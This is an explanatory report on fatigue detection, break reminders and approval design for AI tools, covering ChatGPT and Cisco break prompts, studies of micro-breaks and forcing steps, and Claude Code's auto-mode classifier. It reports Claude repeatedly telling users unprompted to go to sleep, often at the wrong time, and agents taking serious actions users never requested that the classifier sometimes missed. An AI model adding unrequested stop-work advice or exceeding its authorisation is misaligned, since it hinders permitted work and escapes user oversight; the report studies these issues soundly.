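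The EU rule suggests monitoring steering or the car's position in its lane, but the same research programme raises doubts about these signals. The Australian Automobile Association's statement *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* reports that technologies for detecting lane drift were poor indicators of fatigue and that systems that monitored the eyes worked best.

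Insurance claims offer a more direct test of crash prevention. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a study of Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023 with increasingly large bundles of safety features. Claims generally fell as the bundles grew, but the bundle that added a driver attention alert brought no further benefit. The alert may operate too rarely to help, since it activates only after about 20 minutes at speeds between 41 and 86 mph. Deans and colleagues point out that crashes are rare, so a study would need a very large number of drivers to detect an effect.

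### Why desk work is harder

A driver on a motorway performs one continuous task and constantly makes small steering corrections, so a detector receives a steady supply of comparable data. The European Commission exempts slow vehicles partly because steering in towns varies too much for current technology to interpret easily. The developer's work is more like driving in a town, because within a few minutes she writes a message, reads a plan, waits for a test to finish and approves a command.

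Car systems also look mainly for sleepiness, but a developer who approves prompts out of habit may be wide awake. Cars that partly drive themselves present a similar problem. Deans and colleagues cite studies in which people supervising such cars often failed to respond promptly to a threat, even with their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

Good performance labels are harder to obtain for work sessions than for driving, because researchers can count lane departures as they happen, but a bad approval may not cause any visible damage for weeks. A warranted alert can save a driver's life, while a false one only draws a glance at the dashboard, so C/(B + C) is tiny and a carmaker can justify a system whose alarms are mostly false. An assistant that interrupts a developer to save her a few minutes of poor work needs to be right much more often.

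## Suggesting a break: wording, timing and evidence

The mildest response to fatigue is to suggest a break. Some products do this after a set time and others when a detector flags the user. In 2026, users found that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, told them to go to sleep even though no timer or detector had prompted it. Short breaks make people feel better, but the evidence that they improve performance on demanding work is weak, and none of the studies below compared breaks prompted by a detector with breaks prompted by a timer.

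### Timers

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI describes the trigger only as "long sessions" and says it will keep adjusting when the reminders appear.

The wording of OpenAI's break reminder suits a timer, because it mentions only how long the user has been chatting and leaves the decision to her. A timer cannot detect whether she is tired, so "You seem tired" would be unfounded. The buttons are less well chosen, because someone who clicks "This was helpful" may be about to leave or may just like being asked. OpenAI would have to check whether people stop after seeing the reminder, and its post gives no figures on that.

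OpenAI introduced the reminders to keep users in control of their time, not to protect the quality of their work. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* later described them as available to all users, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists them with crisis hotlines among measures for people in distress.

Claude's timer is optional. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, the user chooses how much time with Claude in a day triggers a reminder, and she can then stop, or snooze or dismiss the reminder. She can also set quiet hours, and Claude will remind her of them if she opens it during that time. The settings cover the web, desktop and mobile apps, but the help page does not mention terminal sessions like the developer's.

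Claude's timer adds up the whole day. According to Google's *Take a break reminder*, YouTube's restarts if the viewer pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. If the developer takes a two-hour lunch, a timer like YouTube's would start again afterwards, while one like Claude's would carry on from the morning's total. The restarting timer is therefore better for judging how long she has gone without rest, though the daily total better reflects the length of her day.

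A timer reminds everyone who works long enough, so if few of them are impaired when it goes off, most reminders go to people who are fine. Its advantage is that users know why the reminder appeared and can judge whether it applies to them.

### Breaks triggered by a detector

Webex Contact Center, Cisco's software for call-centre staff, calculates a "burnout" score at the end of each call from the transcript and other call data, and suggests a break if the score crosses a threshold. Cisco trains a separate model for each worker, using at least 120 of their calls from the last 30 active days. The feature works only for phone calls in English. Cisco's guide for administrators gives neither the threshold nor the detector's error rates.

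Cisco's burnout score can change from one call to the next, so it is closer to a measure of momentary stress than of burnout, which usually means exhaustion that builds up over months. The score may even be poor at detecting burnout, because Cisco retrains each model every 15 days on the previous 30 days of data. If a worker becomes more worn out over several months, the model could come to treat her tired calls as normal.

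Cisco's *Enhance wellbeing and engagement with automated wellness breaks* describes a message that lets the worker click "Take a break" or "Later". Ignoring it postpones the break. If she accepts, a one-minute break begins once she has finished with the current caller, and the software sends her no new calls until it ends. This is more useful than a pop-up that suggests a break without holding back new work. The software rejects requests for more than one break every 90 minutes or three per shift.

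Three minutes is about 0.6% of an eight-hour shift. Breaks that take so little time can be worth offering even if most of the alarms are false. But an employer could also give everyone three one-minute breaks at fixed times without exceeding Cisco's limit, so a detector is worth having only if a one-minute break helps more when the detector finds signs of fatigue than at a fixed time.

Cisco tells workers and administrators, in separate guides, that such breaks are "proven" to help, but it names no study in either. Its reporting tool lets employers compare staff who have the feature with staff who don't. That comparison could mislead if managers turn the feature on for the people who seem most stressed. But administrators can turn it on for individual workers, so a large call centre could assign it at random to test whether the breaks help.

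### Why Claude told people to sleep

By May 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit had reported that Claude was telling them to go to sleep, and some of the reports were months old. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected examples in the *Fortune* article *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*. Claude told some users simply to "get some rest". It told another, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" One user wrote that Claude often suggested, at around 8:30 in the morning, that they rest and carry on "in the morning".

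Some users found the messages thoughtful and others found them annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. Hundreds of complaints do not show how common the behaviour was, since people rarely post about conversations where nothing odd happens.

Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) likewise reports that it was a quirk, not a built-in feature. McAllister's description does not explain what caused it.

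One of users' two theories was that Anthropic had added the messages deliberately to promote wellbeing. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it. That argument is weak, since the length of a conversation is visible in the conversation itself, and a company could train a model to suggest rest in long ones. McAllister's post is better evidence against the theory, because a company would be unlikely to promise to fix something it had added on purpose.

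The other theory was that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a recent deal gave the company much more of it. DPA notes that Claude had suffered several outages that year because of rising demand, so Anthropic had a reason to want less use. But nobody has produced evidence linking that motive to the messages, and Anthropic already has usage limits, which restrict demand far more reliably than a suggestion people can ignore.

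The experts quoted in *Fortune* offered three other explanations:

- Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thinks Claude may be repeating phrases that its training data contains in similar situations. This could explain the wording, but other companies presumably train their models on much the same books, so it doesn't explain why Claude would do it so often.
- Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggests that a system prompt may be responsible. This is a set of instructions that the company gives the model and users don't normally see. He did not identify an instruction that would have this effect.
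- Derikiants also suggests that Claude may wind up a conversation when its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, is nearly full. This fits reports that the messages came after long chats. It would also explain the advice at 8:30 a.m., because how full the window is has nothing to do with the time of day.

Nobody quoted had tested any of these, and Derikiants said a definite answer would need research by Anthropic. The company could rerun saved conversations, changing only their length, the stated time or the system prompt, and count how often the advice appears.

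It is also unclear whether later models still give unprompted advice to rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, scores ten character traits, but this is not one of them. The closest is "wet blanket", an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone, on which Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. That result is weak evidence about sleep advice, because a friendly "get some rest" might count as warmth instead. The scores also come from simulated conversations, which Anthropic acknowledges give limited coverage of very long sessions, where people reported the messages.

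The episode shows what can go wrong when a model gives advice about a state it cannot measure. At 8:30 a.m. the advice would be wrong for most people, and if the user had worked through the night, Claude would have been right only by luck.

A user cannot easily tell whether an assistant's remark about her tiredness is informed or a lucky guess. A pop-up about a long session shows why it appeared, whereas a personal message telling her to go to bed sounds as if the assistant has noticed something about her. Liphardt warns that people readily "project life into" these models. After several mistaken messages, she may also ignore one that comes when she really is too tired to work.

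Giving the model the user's local time would prevent the most absurd mistakes, though not those affecting night-shift workers. It would be safer for the model not to mention tiredness unless the user does, and for the product to send reminders on a stated basis and with a limit on repeats. The optional timers described above meet the first of these two conditions for reminders. Anthropic introduced them on 9 July 2026, two months after the sleep messages made the news. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) attributes the wider feature to interviews with users and does not mention the sleep messages.

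### Do short breaks help?

In 2022, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of micro-breaks (pauses of up to ten minutes) that pooled 22 samples totalling 2,335 people. Breaks raised vigour by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35. These effects are small but fairly reliable. An average person who had taken a break would feel more energetic than about 64% of people who hadn't.

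The effect on performance was only 0.16 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from roughly −0.04 to 0.36, so breaks might do nothing for performance or might help it as much as they help vigour. Performance clearly improved only on less demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped more. The researchers suggest that recovering from very draining work may take more than ten minutes.

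That is discouraging for a one-minute break between difficult calls, but somewhat more encouraging for the developer, since approving routine commands is undemanding work. There is also a risk that the developer will feel refreshed and more confident after a break without reviewing commands any better.

Only one of the studies here tested whether it helps to have a detector time the breaks. In *An oculometrics-based biofeedback system to impede fatigue development during computer work* (2019), Marandi, Madeleine and colleagues had 20 young adults at Aalborg University in Denmark memorise patterns of connected dots and redraw them with a mouse. Each person did this for just over half an hour on each of two days, one week apart. On one day they asked for a break whenever they felt tired, and on the other an eye tracker triggered the breaks. Half the participants started with the eye tracker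 version.

The detector used five measures, including blink rate, eyelid closure and changes in pupil size. The researchers had trained it on 38 other people. About every three minutes, it estimated whether the participant was fatigued, which the researchers defined as a rating of 5 or more on the Karolinska scale. This threshold is low, since 5 means "neither alert nor sleepy". If the detector found fatigue, the task stopped for 25 seconds of shoulder exercises and mindful breathing.

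Participants rated their workload at 55 on the NASA-TLX when the detector chose their breaks and 65 when they chose their own. The difference was statistically significant, and 13 of the 20 reported a lower workload with the detector. They took about the same number of breaks, averaging 2.9 with the detector and 2.5 without it. Neither their performance nor their sleepiness ratings differed significantly.

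The results of Marandi and colleagues do not support their conclusion that breaks timed by eye tracking reduce fatigue. The detector was right 69% of the time. Participants rated themselves as fatigued in only 55 of the 180 periods, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have been right just as often. With a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 74%, about half of its alarms would have come when people did not rate themselves as fatigued.

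A likelier explanation is that participants were glad not to have to decide when to take a break. When they chose their own breaks, they had to keep checking how tired they were while memorising patterns and competing for a cash prize. A timer would also have made that decision for them, but the trial had no timer group. The trial therefore gives some support for having a product choose when to suggest a break, but very little for having it detect fatigue first.

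### When to interrupt

A suggestion to take a break is less disruptive at a natural stopping point, such as the end of a subtask. In 2008 Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey tested software that held back notifications until the user reached such a point. People were less frustrated and responded to the notifications faster than when they appeared immediately.

*Happy and productive at work* describes a 2020 Microsoft Research study that tried to predict good moments for breaks. It followed 25 people for three weeks. Software recorded their computer activity, heart rate and facial expressions. Participants also listed their tasks each day and reported their progress and mood every hour. The researchers built a model for each person that estimated the value of carrying on, switching tasks or taking a break, giving equal weight to progress, mood and a combined measure of productivity and stress.

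On average, computer activity was the most useful information, but facial expressions were most useful for one participant and details of the task for two others. A model built for everyone in the same job did not reliably capture what mattered for each person. This is further evidence for using personal baselines.

When the researchers put the models into a working tool, people agreed with the timing of 77% of its suggestions to take a break and 85.7% of its suggestions to switch tasks. Those figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because many office workers would probably agree that a break was a good idea if asked at a random moment. People also found the suggestions hard to act on because they didn't want to stop what they were doing. This may be the more important finding for a product, since a well-timed suggestion doesn't help if the user keeps working.

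In *AdaptAI*, Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent system that combined a wearable camera, screen images, a microphone and a heart monitor with language models. Every 15 minutes the system could suggest a short break or some exercise, but it waited if the user was doing something important, such as attending a meeting or giving a presentation. It explained each suggestion so that users could decide whether to accept it.

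Fifteen people did about 40 minutes of maths, typing, web design and data entry with an ordinary chatbot, and did the same tasks with AdaptAI. On average, they rated their stress at 2.72 out of 5 with AdaptAI, compared with 3.16 with the ordinary chatbot, and their focus at 3.98, compared with 3.59. The paper does not report varying the order of the two conditions, so people may have found the tasks easier with AdaptAI because they had done them before. AdaptAI also gave advice on the tasks and adjusted its chatbot's tone to the user's stress, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the breaks. The abstract reports that people got more done, but the results consist of their own ratings.

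An AI assistant can find natural stopping points without a camera or a heart monitor. It can detect when it has finished a task, when tests have passed and when it is about to start a job that will run for ten minutes without the user's input. A user who takes a break during that job loses almost no working time and does not have to abandon a half-finished thought.

AdaptAI's rule of waiting during important work makes sense in a meeting, but the developer's most important step is running the command that deletes customer records, and a break suggested afterwards comes too late to help. The assistant should suggest the break before that stage begins. It might write, "You've been working for about six hours, and the test run will take ten minutes. Do you want to pause before we change the live database?" This gives a reason and a convenient time for the break without making any claim about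 how tired she is.

### A trial of detection against a timer

Researchers could test whether detection is worth the trouble by repeating Anthropic's test of dangerous commands with people randomly assigned to three groups. One group would get no break suggestions, and another would get them when a detector flagged fatigue. In the third, the timer group, each person would get suggestions at the times the detector had chosen for someone else. The detector and timer groups would then get the same number of suggestions at the same points in the session, and would differ only in whether the timing matched the person's own state. If the timer group used an ordinary hourly timer instead, the detector might produce better results just by placing breaks later in the day, which a better timer could also do.

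The main outcome would be the share of people who refuse a planted dangerous command. The researchers should choose when it appears at random before the session begins, because if it always came right after a break, the study could not show whether any benefit lasted. They should also measure how many safe commands people reject and how much work they finish in the whole session, breaks included. The main analysis has to include people who ignored the suggestions, since those who accept a break may be more careful to begin with.

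The number of people needed depends on how much better the detector is. The table assumes a baseline catch rate of 13.6%, taken from Anthropic's test, with one planted command per person and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Assumption | Caught with timer | Caught with detector | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the detector's breaks help, and everyone takes them | 13.6% | 20% | about 530 |
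| Only the detector's breaks help, and half of users take them | 13.6% | 16.8% | about 1,970 |
| Both kinds of break help, and everyone takes them | 17% | 20% | about 2,630 |

Under the most favourable assumption, three groups would need about 1,600 people in total, compared with the 1,053 in Anthropic's test. The last row's assumption about timers is more realistic, but it would require nearly 7,900 people. Researchers could reduce that number by testing each person once a day for four days. If the correlation between one person's results on different days were 0.2, about 1,050 people per group, or 3,150 in total, would be enough, provided that catching one planted command did not make people much more alert to the next.

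A smaller trial should first check whether breaks help at all. If a break late in the session raised the catch rate from 5% back to the 17% seen early in Anthropic's test, comparing about 105 people who took a break with 105 who didn't would probably show it. If breaks do help but the larger trial finds no worthwhile advantage for the detector, a product should use the timer, which needs no record of how anyone types, speaks or reviews.

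## Changing the work instead of stopping it

A product can help a tired user avoid bad decisions without detecting her fatigue, by changing which decisions she has to make, when she makes them and who else checks them. These changes can apply to everyone, so they don't depend on how accurately a product detects fatigue. The best evidence is for automatic checks of routine actions. Extra steps that make people think before accepting an assistant's suggestion have produced mixed results, and nobody appears to have tested whether delaying an approval overnight leads to a better decision.

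### Shorter outputs and a summary of the session

The mildest change is to give the user less to read. The assistant could report a finished task in five lines instead of fifty, and keep a short record of her decisions so far. This mainly helps with mental fatigue, because she has less to hold in mind. It does little for habituation if the number of prompts stays the same.

An assistant that shortens its answers for a tired user should cut its justifications before it cuts facts that make checking easy, such as the number of records a command will delete. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

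Wani built RecalibrateGPT, a chat interface, to reduce "AI fatigue". It has a button that condenses the conversation into established facts, open questions and a next step. Twelve daily users of language models compared screens from a simulated conversation about a new diabetes diagnosis, with and without the system's buttons. All twelve found RecalibrateGPT less tiring, and they rated its workload at 2.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary chat.

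The participants saw the two versions side by side after a briefing on the study's aim, so they could easily guess which one Wani hoped they would prefer. The same 12 people had supplied the complaints that the buttons address. Nobody worked through a long session, and Wani did not measure errors. The ratings suggest that people like the idea, but the study did not test whether a summary improves a tired person's decisions.

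A summary can also leave out the detail that matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and a tidy summary encourages the same kind of trust. They suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of actions. They also warn that if a company trains its models on users' approvals, tired users could reward text that is easy to skim.

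### Grouping small approvals

The assistant could finish a unit of work and present it for a single review instead of asking for 50 approvals an hour. This addresses habituation by showing the user fewer prompts, but a batch can be too large.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise AI agents and repair their mistakes. In one version, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, they also checked it at intermediate points that the researchers chose to minimise the total time. People finished about 14% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This shows that one large review can be worse than several smaller ones. The experiment did not test a check after every step, so it does not show that grouping checks is better than prompting for each step.

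A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *r* the time needed to redo a step and *p* the small chance that a step contains a mistake. If a mistake spoils every later step in the batch, checking after every *n* steps costs roughly

c/n + rp(n + 1)/2

per step, which is lowest when n = √(2c/rp). With a 20-second check, 30 seconds to redo a step and a 2% chance of a mistake, the best batch is about eight steps. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5%, it is about 16.

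These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake and that the assistant can undo its work. A tired reviewer may miss more mistakes in a long batch, which favours shorter ones. An irreversible action, such as deleting the customer records, should never run before the review.

Batched reviews can also miss actions that leave no trace in the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A list of changed files would not show that the agent had read a password or run a command on another system, so the review should also list the agent's actions.

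### Automatic checks for routine actions

Software can check the three-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, so giving it routine checks spares the user much of the monotonous work that leads to habituation and the vigilance decrement. In Claude Code's auto mode, the assistant can read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier. A fast filter examines each action and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. Anthropic withholds the assistant's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the result.

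When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's test, far more than the human testers did, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and real cases can be more ambiguous. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

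Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

This comparison cannot show that auto mode caused the difference. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have had different skills or tasks. People working on live systems had good reason to keep manual approval, and their work gives more opportunities for serious harm. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

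Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear different. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode.

The figures also leave out harm that users explicitly requested. If the tired developer asks Claude to delete the wrong records, a classifier that checks whether she authorised the action may let it through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. Vague instructions from a tired user could make that error more likely.

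Automatic checks might also help by giving the user fewer prompts to read. Yan tested this with three groups of people using a simulated assistant. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

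| How people controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model screened the actions first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Users' own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People did not become stricter when they saw fewer prompts. Screening raised the share of prompts that concerned unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, yet people refused no more of them. Those with standing rules did worst, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they saw. However, the sessions were short, so participants had little time to get used to the prompts. Fewer prompts may help more after several hours.

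A product could instead create standing permissions from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. Otherwise, a few hours of careless approvals could lead to permanent permissions.

### Friction before irreversible actions

Friction is a deliberate step that makes the user think or wait before an action goes ahead. Before a developer deletes records, for example, the product could ask how many she expects to delete and then show her the real number. A mismatch would reveal a misunderstanding that another "Are you sure?" prompt would not. The question mainly addresses habituation, because she can't answer it by reflex.

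Researchers call steps of this kind cognitive forcing. In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, while others had a forcing step, such as having to wait for the advice.

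When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. The forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the damage from bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing groups did no better than the people who saw the advice immediately.

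Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but were only slightly less keen to use them often, and that difference could be due to chance. People who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, which is more worrying for product teams. A company that removes friction because of low satisfaction ratings could therefore remove the designs that work.

Newer tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group answered questions about a plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only against the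 "what if" group. Neither exercise was clearly better than having no questions, and doing both did not help. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

*AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort. Mental fatigue also makes people less willing to make an effort, so friction might work least well when people are tired and need it most. However, none of these experiments tested people after hours of work.

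Friction loses its effect if it appears too often, because people can get used to even an elaborate confirmation screen. A product should reserve it for actions that are serious and hard to undo. Making the action reversible is better where possible, for example by backing up the database or hiding records for 30 days before deleting them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for limits, visibility or ways to undo actions.

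### Conversation during monotonous work

An assistant could also interrupt a run of routine approvals with a question about the work. The closest evidence comes from driving. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied passive fatigue, the loss of alertness from having too little to do. Forty people sat behind the wheel of a self-driving prototype on a test track, ready to take over. Late in the drive, a voice assistant talked to 25 of them for two minutes about their surroundings.

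These drivers' ratings on the Karolinska sleepiness scale fell after the conversation, and they were less sleepy than the 15 who had no conversation. But they gave the second rating only about a minute after the conversation ended, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted. The researchers had also told participants that an assistant might talk to them, which could have influenced the ratings. The drivers were asked to take over the car shortly afterwards, but the paper does not report whether the conversation improved their response.

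Some participants said such conversations could be distracting. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems, co-funded the research, and two of the researchers work there. Asking the developer what the next command will change would at least keep the conversation on the task, but it would also give her more to read and answer. It seems better suited to monotony than to exhaustion after difficult work.

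### Waiting until the next day

If a decision is serious but not urgent, the product can hold it until the user has slept, which addresses both sleepiness and mental fatigue. In the meantime, the assistant could back up the database, count the affected records and list anything unusual, so that the developer is better informed as well as rested.

A developer who approves everything by habit may still do so at nine in the morning, because dangerous commands are just as rare then. She may also have forgotten why she wanted the deletion. If the product holds many decisions, she will start the day with a queue that she wants to clear quickly. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when the command would stop a leak of customer data. A hold therefore makes most sense for a few irreversible actions with no deadline, and users need a quick way to override it in an emergency.

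### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps with any decline in performance that affects only the first reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional human review for consequential actions and recommend that reviewers not benefit from the approval.

The gain from adding a second reviewer depends on how well each person reviews and whether they miss the same things. If two people each catch 17% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, together they catch 31%. If both are tired and each catch 5%, together they catch about 10%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some commands are hard for everyone to recognise as dangerous.

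The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A colleague's approval could influence a reviewer similarly, although the experiment did not test that.

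Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs, appears to vary with accountability. Making each reviewer answerable for her own decision may therefore help.

The second reviewer can also be software. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 commands that people had approved, while people stopped 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Adding these people's reviews to auto mode would have raised its catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A rested specialist who knew the system might raise it much more.

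### Rotation and enforced breaks

Rotation means moving people to a different task or passing the reviewing to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between work with and without AI, and dividing long, high-stakes supervision into shifts. A change of task can relieve monotony and mental fatigue, but moving from one approval queue to another may change little. The drawback of passing on the reviewing is that the new reviewer does not know which commands are normal for the project.

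There is little evidence that frequent rotation improves detection, and the study of airport screeners found no benefit from stopping after 20 minutes. For software teams, rotating at the end of a task seems safer than rotating every half hour, because the next person inherits less unfinished work.

Unlike a break prompt, an enforced break stops the product from accepting approvals for a time. Even users who misjudge their fatigue have to pause, but they may not rest. A developer might answer email or switch to a tool without the restriction. Short breaks have not clearly improved performance on demanding work, so there is little reason to lock everyone out at fixed intervals.

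### Bainbridge's objection

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and know less about what it is doing, but they still have to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents. Claude Code's auto mode is a clear example. After repeated blocks, it returns approvals to a user who may not have read a command for weeks, just when the commands have become doubtful.

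One reply is that approving hundreds of harmless commands gives a person little practice at recognising a dangerous one. Bainbridge's objection is stronger when the assistant also takes over the underlying work, since a developer who no longer writes database commands may lose the knowledge she needs to judge them.

Users may also change how they supervise rather than withdraw. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. That suggests they still follow the work, although people who become experienced users may have been more engaged to begin with. Users who interrupt an agent that has misunderstood the task might also still miss a single dangerous command.

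A third reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users evaluate the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent. Their evidence that using AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it is still tentative, since it includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. That would give the developer more useful practice than clicking through approvals, so keeping every routine prompt would be a poor way to preserve those skills. When auto mode returns control to her, it should show what it blocked and why, so that she doesn't have to reconstruct the session before making her first decision.

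## Paternalism, consent and who may see the data

An enforced break or an overnight hold overrides what the user wants at that moment, so it needs a stronger justification than a reminder does. Preventing harm to customers or patients is often reason enough, but protecting the user from her own choices usually isn't, because she has a strong claim to decide how long she works and detectors often misjudge who is impaired. A fatigue estimate is also a personal record that her employer could use against her.

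### From Mill to the nudge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people, a rule now called the harm principle. Others may warn her, reason with her or plead with her for her own good, but not force her. One of Mill's reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, which may not hold when they are fatigued.

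Mill made an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge only might give way, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. But Mill did not extend that freedom to children, delirious people, or anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought. A developer approving her three-hundredth command might be in that state.

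Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides even a fully voluntary choice. He accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only when the choice is substantially involuntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. He listed fatigue among the circumstances that can temporarily distort a choice, and he demanded clearer evidence that a choice was voluntary when it was riskier or harder to reverse.

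However, fatigue comes in degrees, and most people make many sound decisions while tired. Treating every decision by a tired user as involuntary would be hard paternalism, even if it were described as soft.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler kind of influence, which they called libertarian paternalism. A nudge presents options in a way that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing what it costs. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level instead of banning crisps. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off by their own standards.

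Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that a nudge can still threaten autonomy if it exploits flaws in people's reasoning, whereas an honest argument leaves them in control. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that outsiders can identify what people would want if they reasoned perfectly. His objection applies to the developer, who may want both to finish tonight and to be rested tomorrow, without either wish being more truly her own.

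It is also uncertain how well nudges work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When another team adjusted the data for unpublished failures, the average fell almost to zero. Some nudges may still work well, but a company can't assume that its own will.

### Four kinds of intervention

Mill would have allowed a suggestion that the user can dismiss, just as he allowed warning someone about an unsafe bridge. A reminder tells her how long she has worked and leaves the choice to her. A large "Take a break" button beside a faint "Continue" link is more questionable because it relies on her not looking closely, and tired people have less attention to spare. A suggestion is also harder to refuse if her manager can see that she dismissed it.

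A limit that the user set earlier restricts what she can choose now, but she authorized it herself. Philosophers often compare such limits to Ulysses's order that his crew tie him to the mast, which let him hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The developer might similarly ask Claude each morning to block changes to the live database after 8 p.m.

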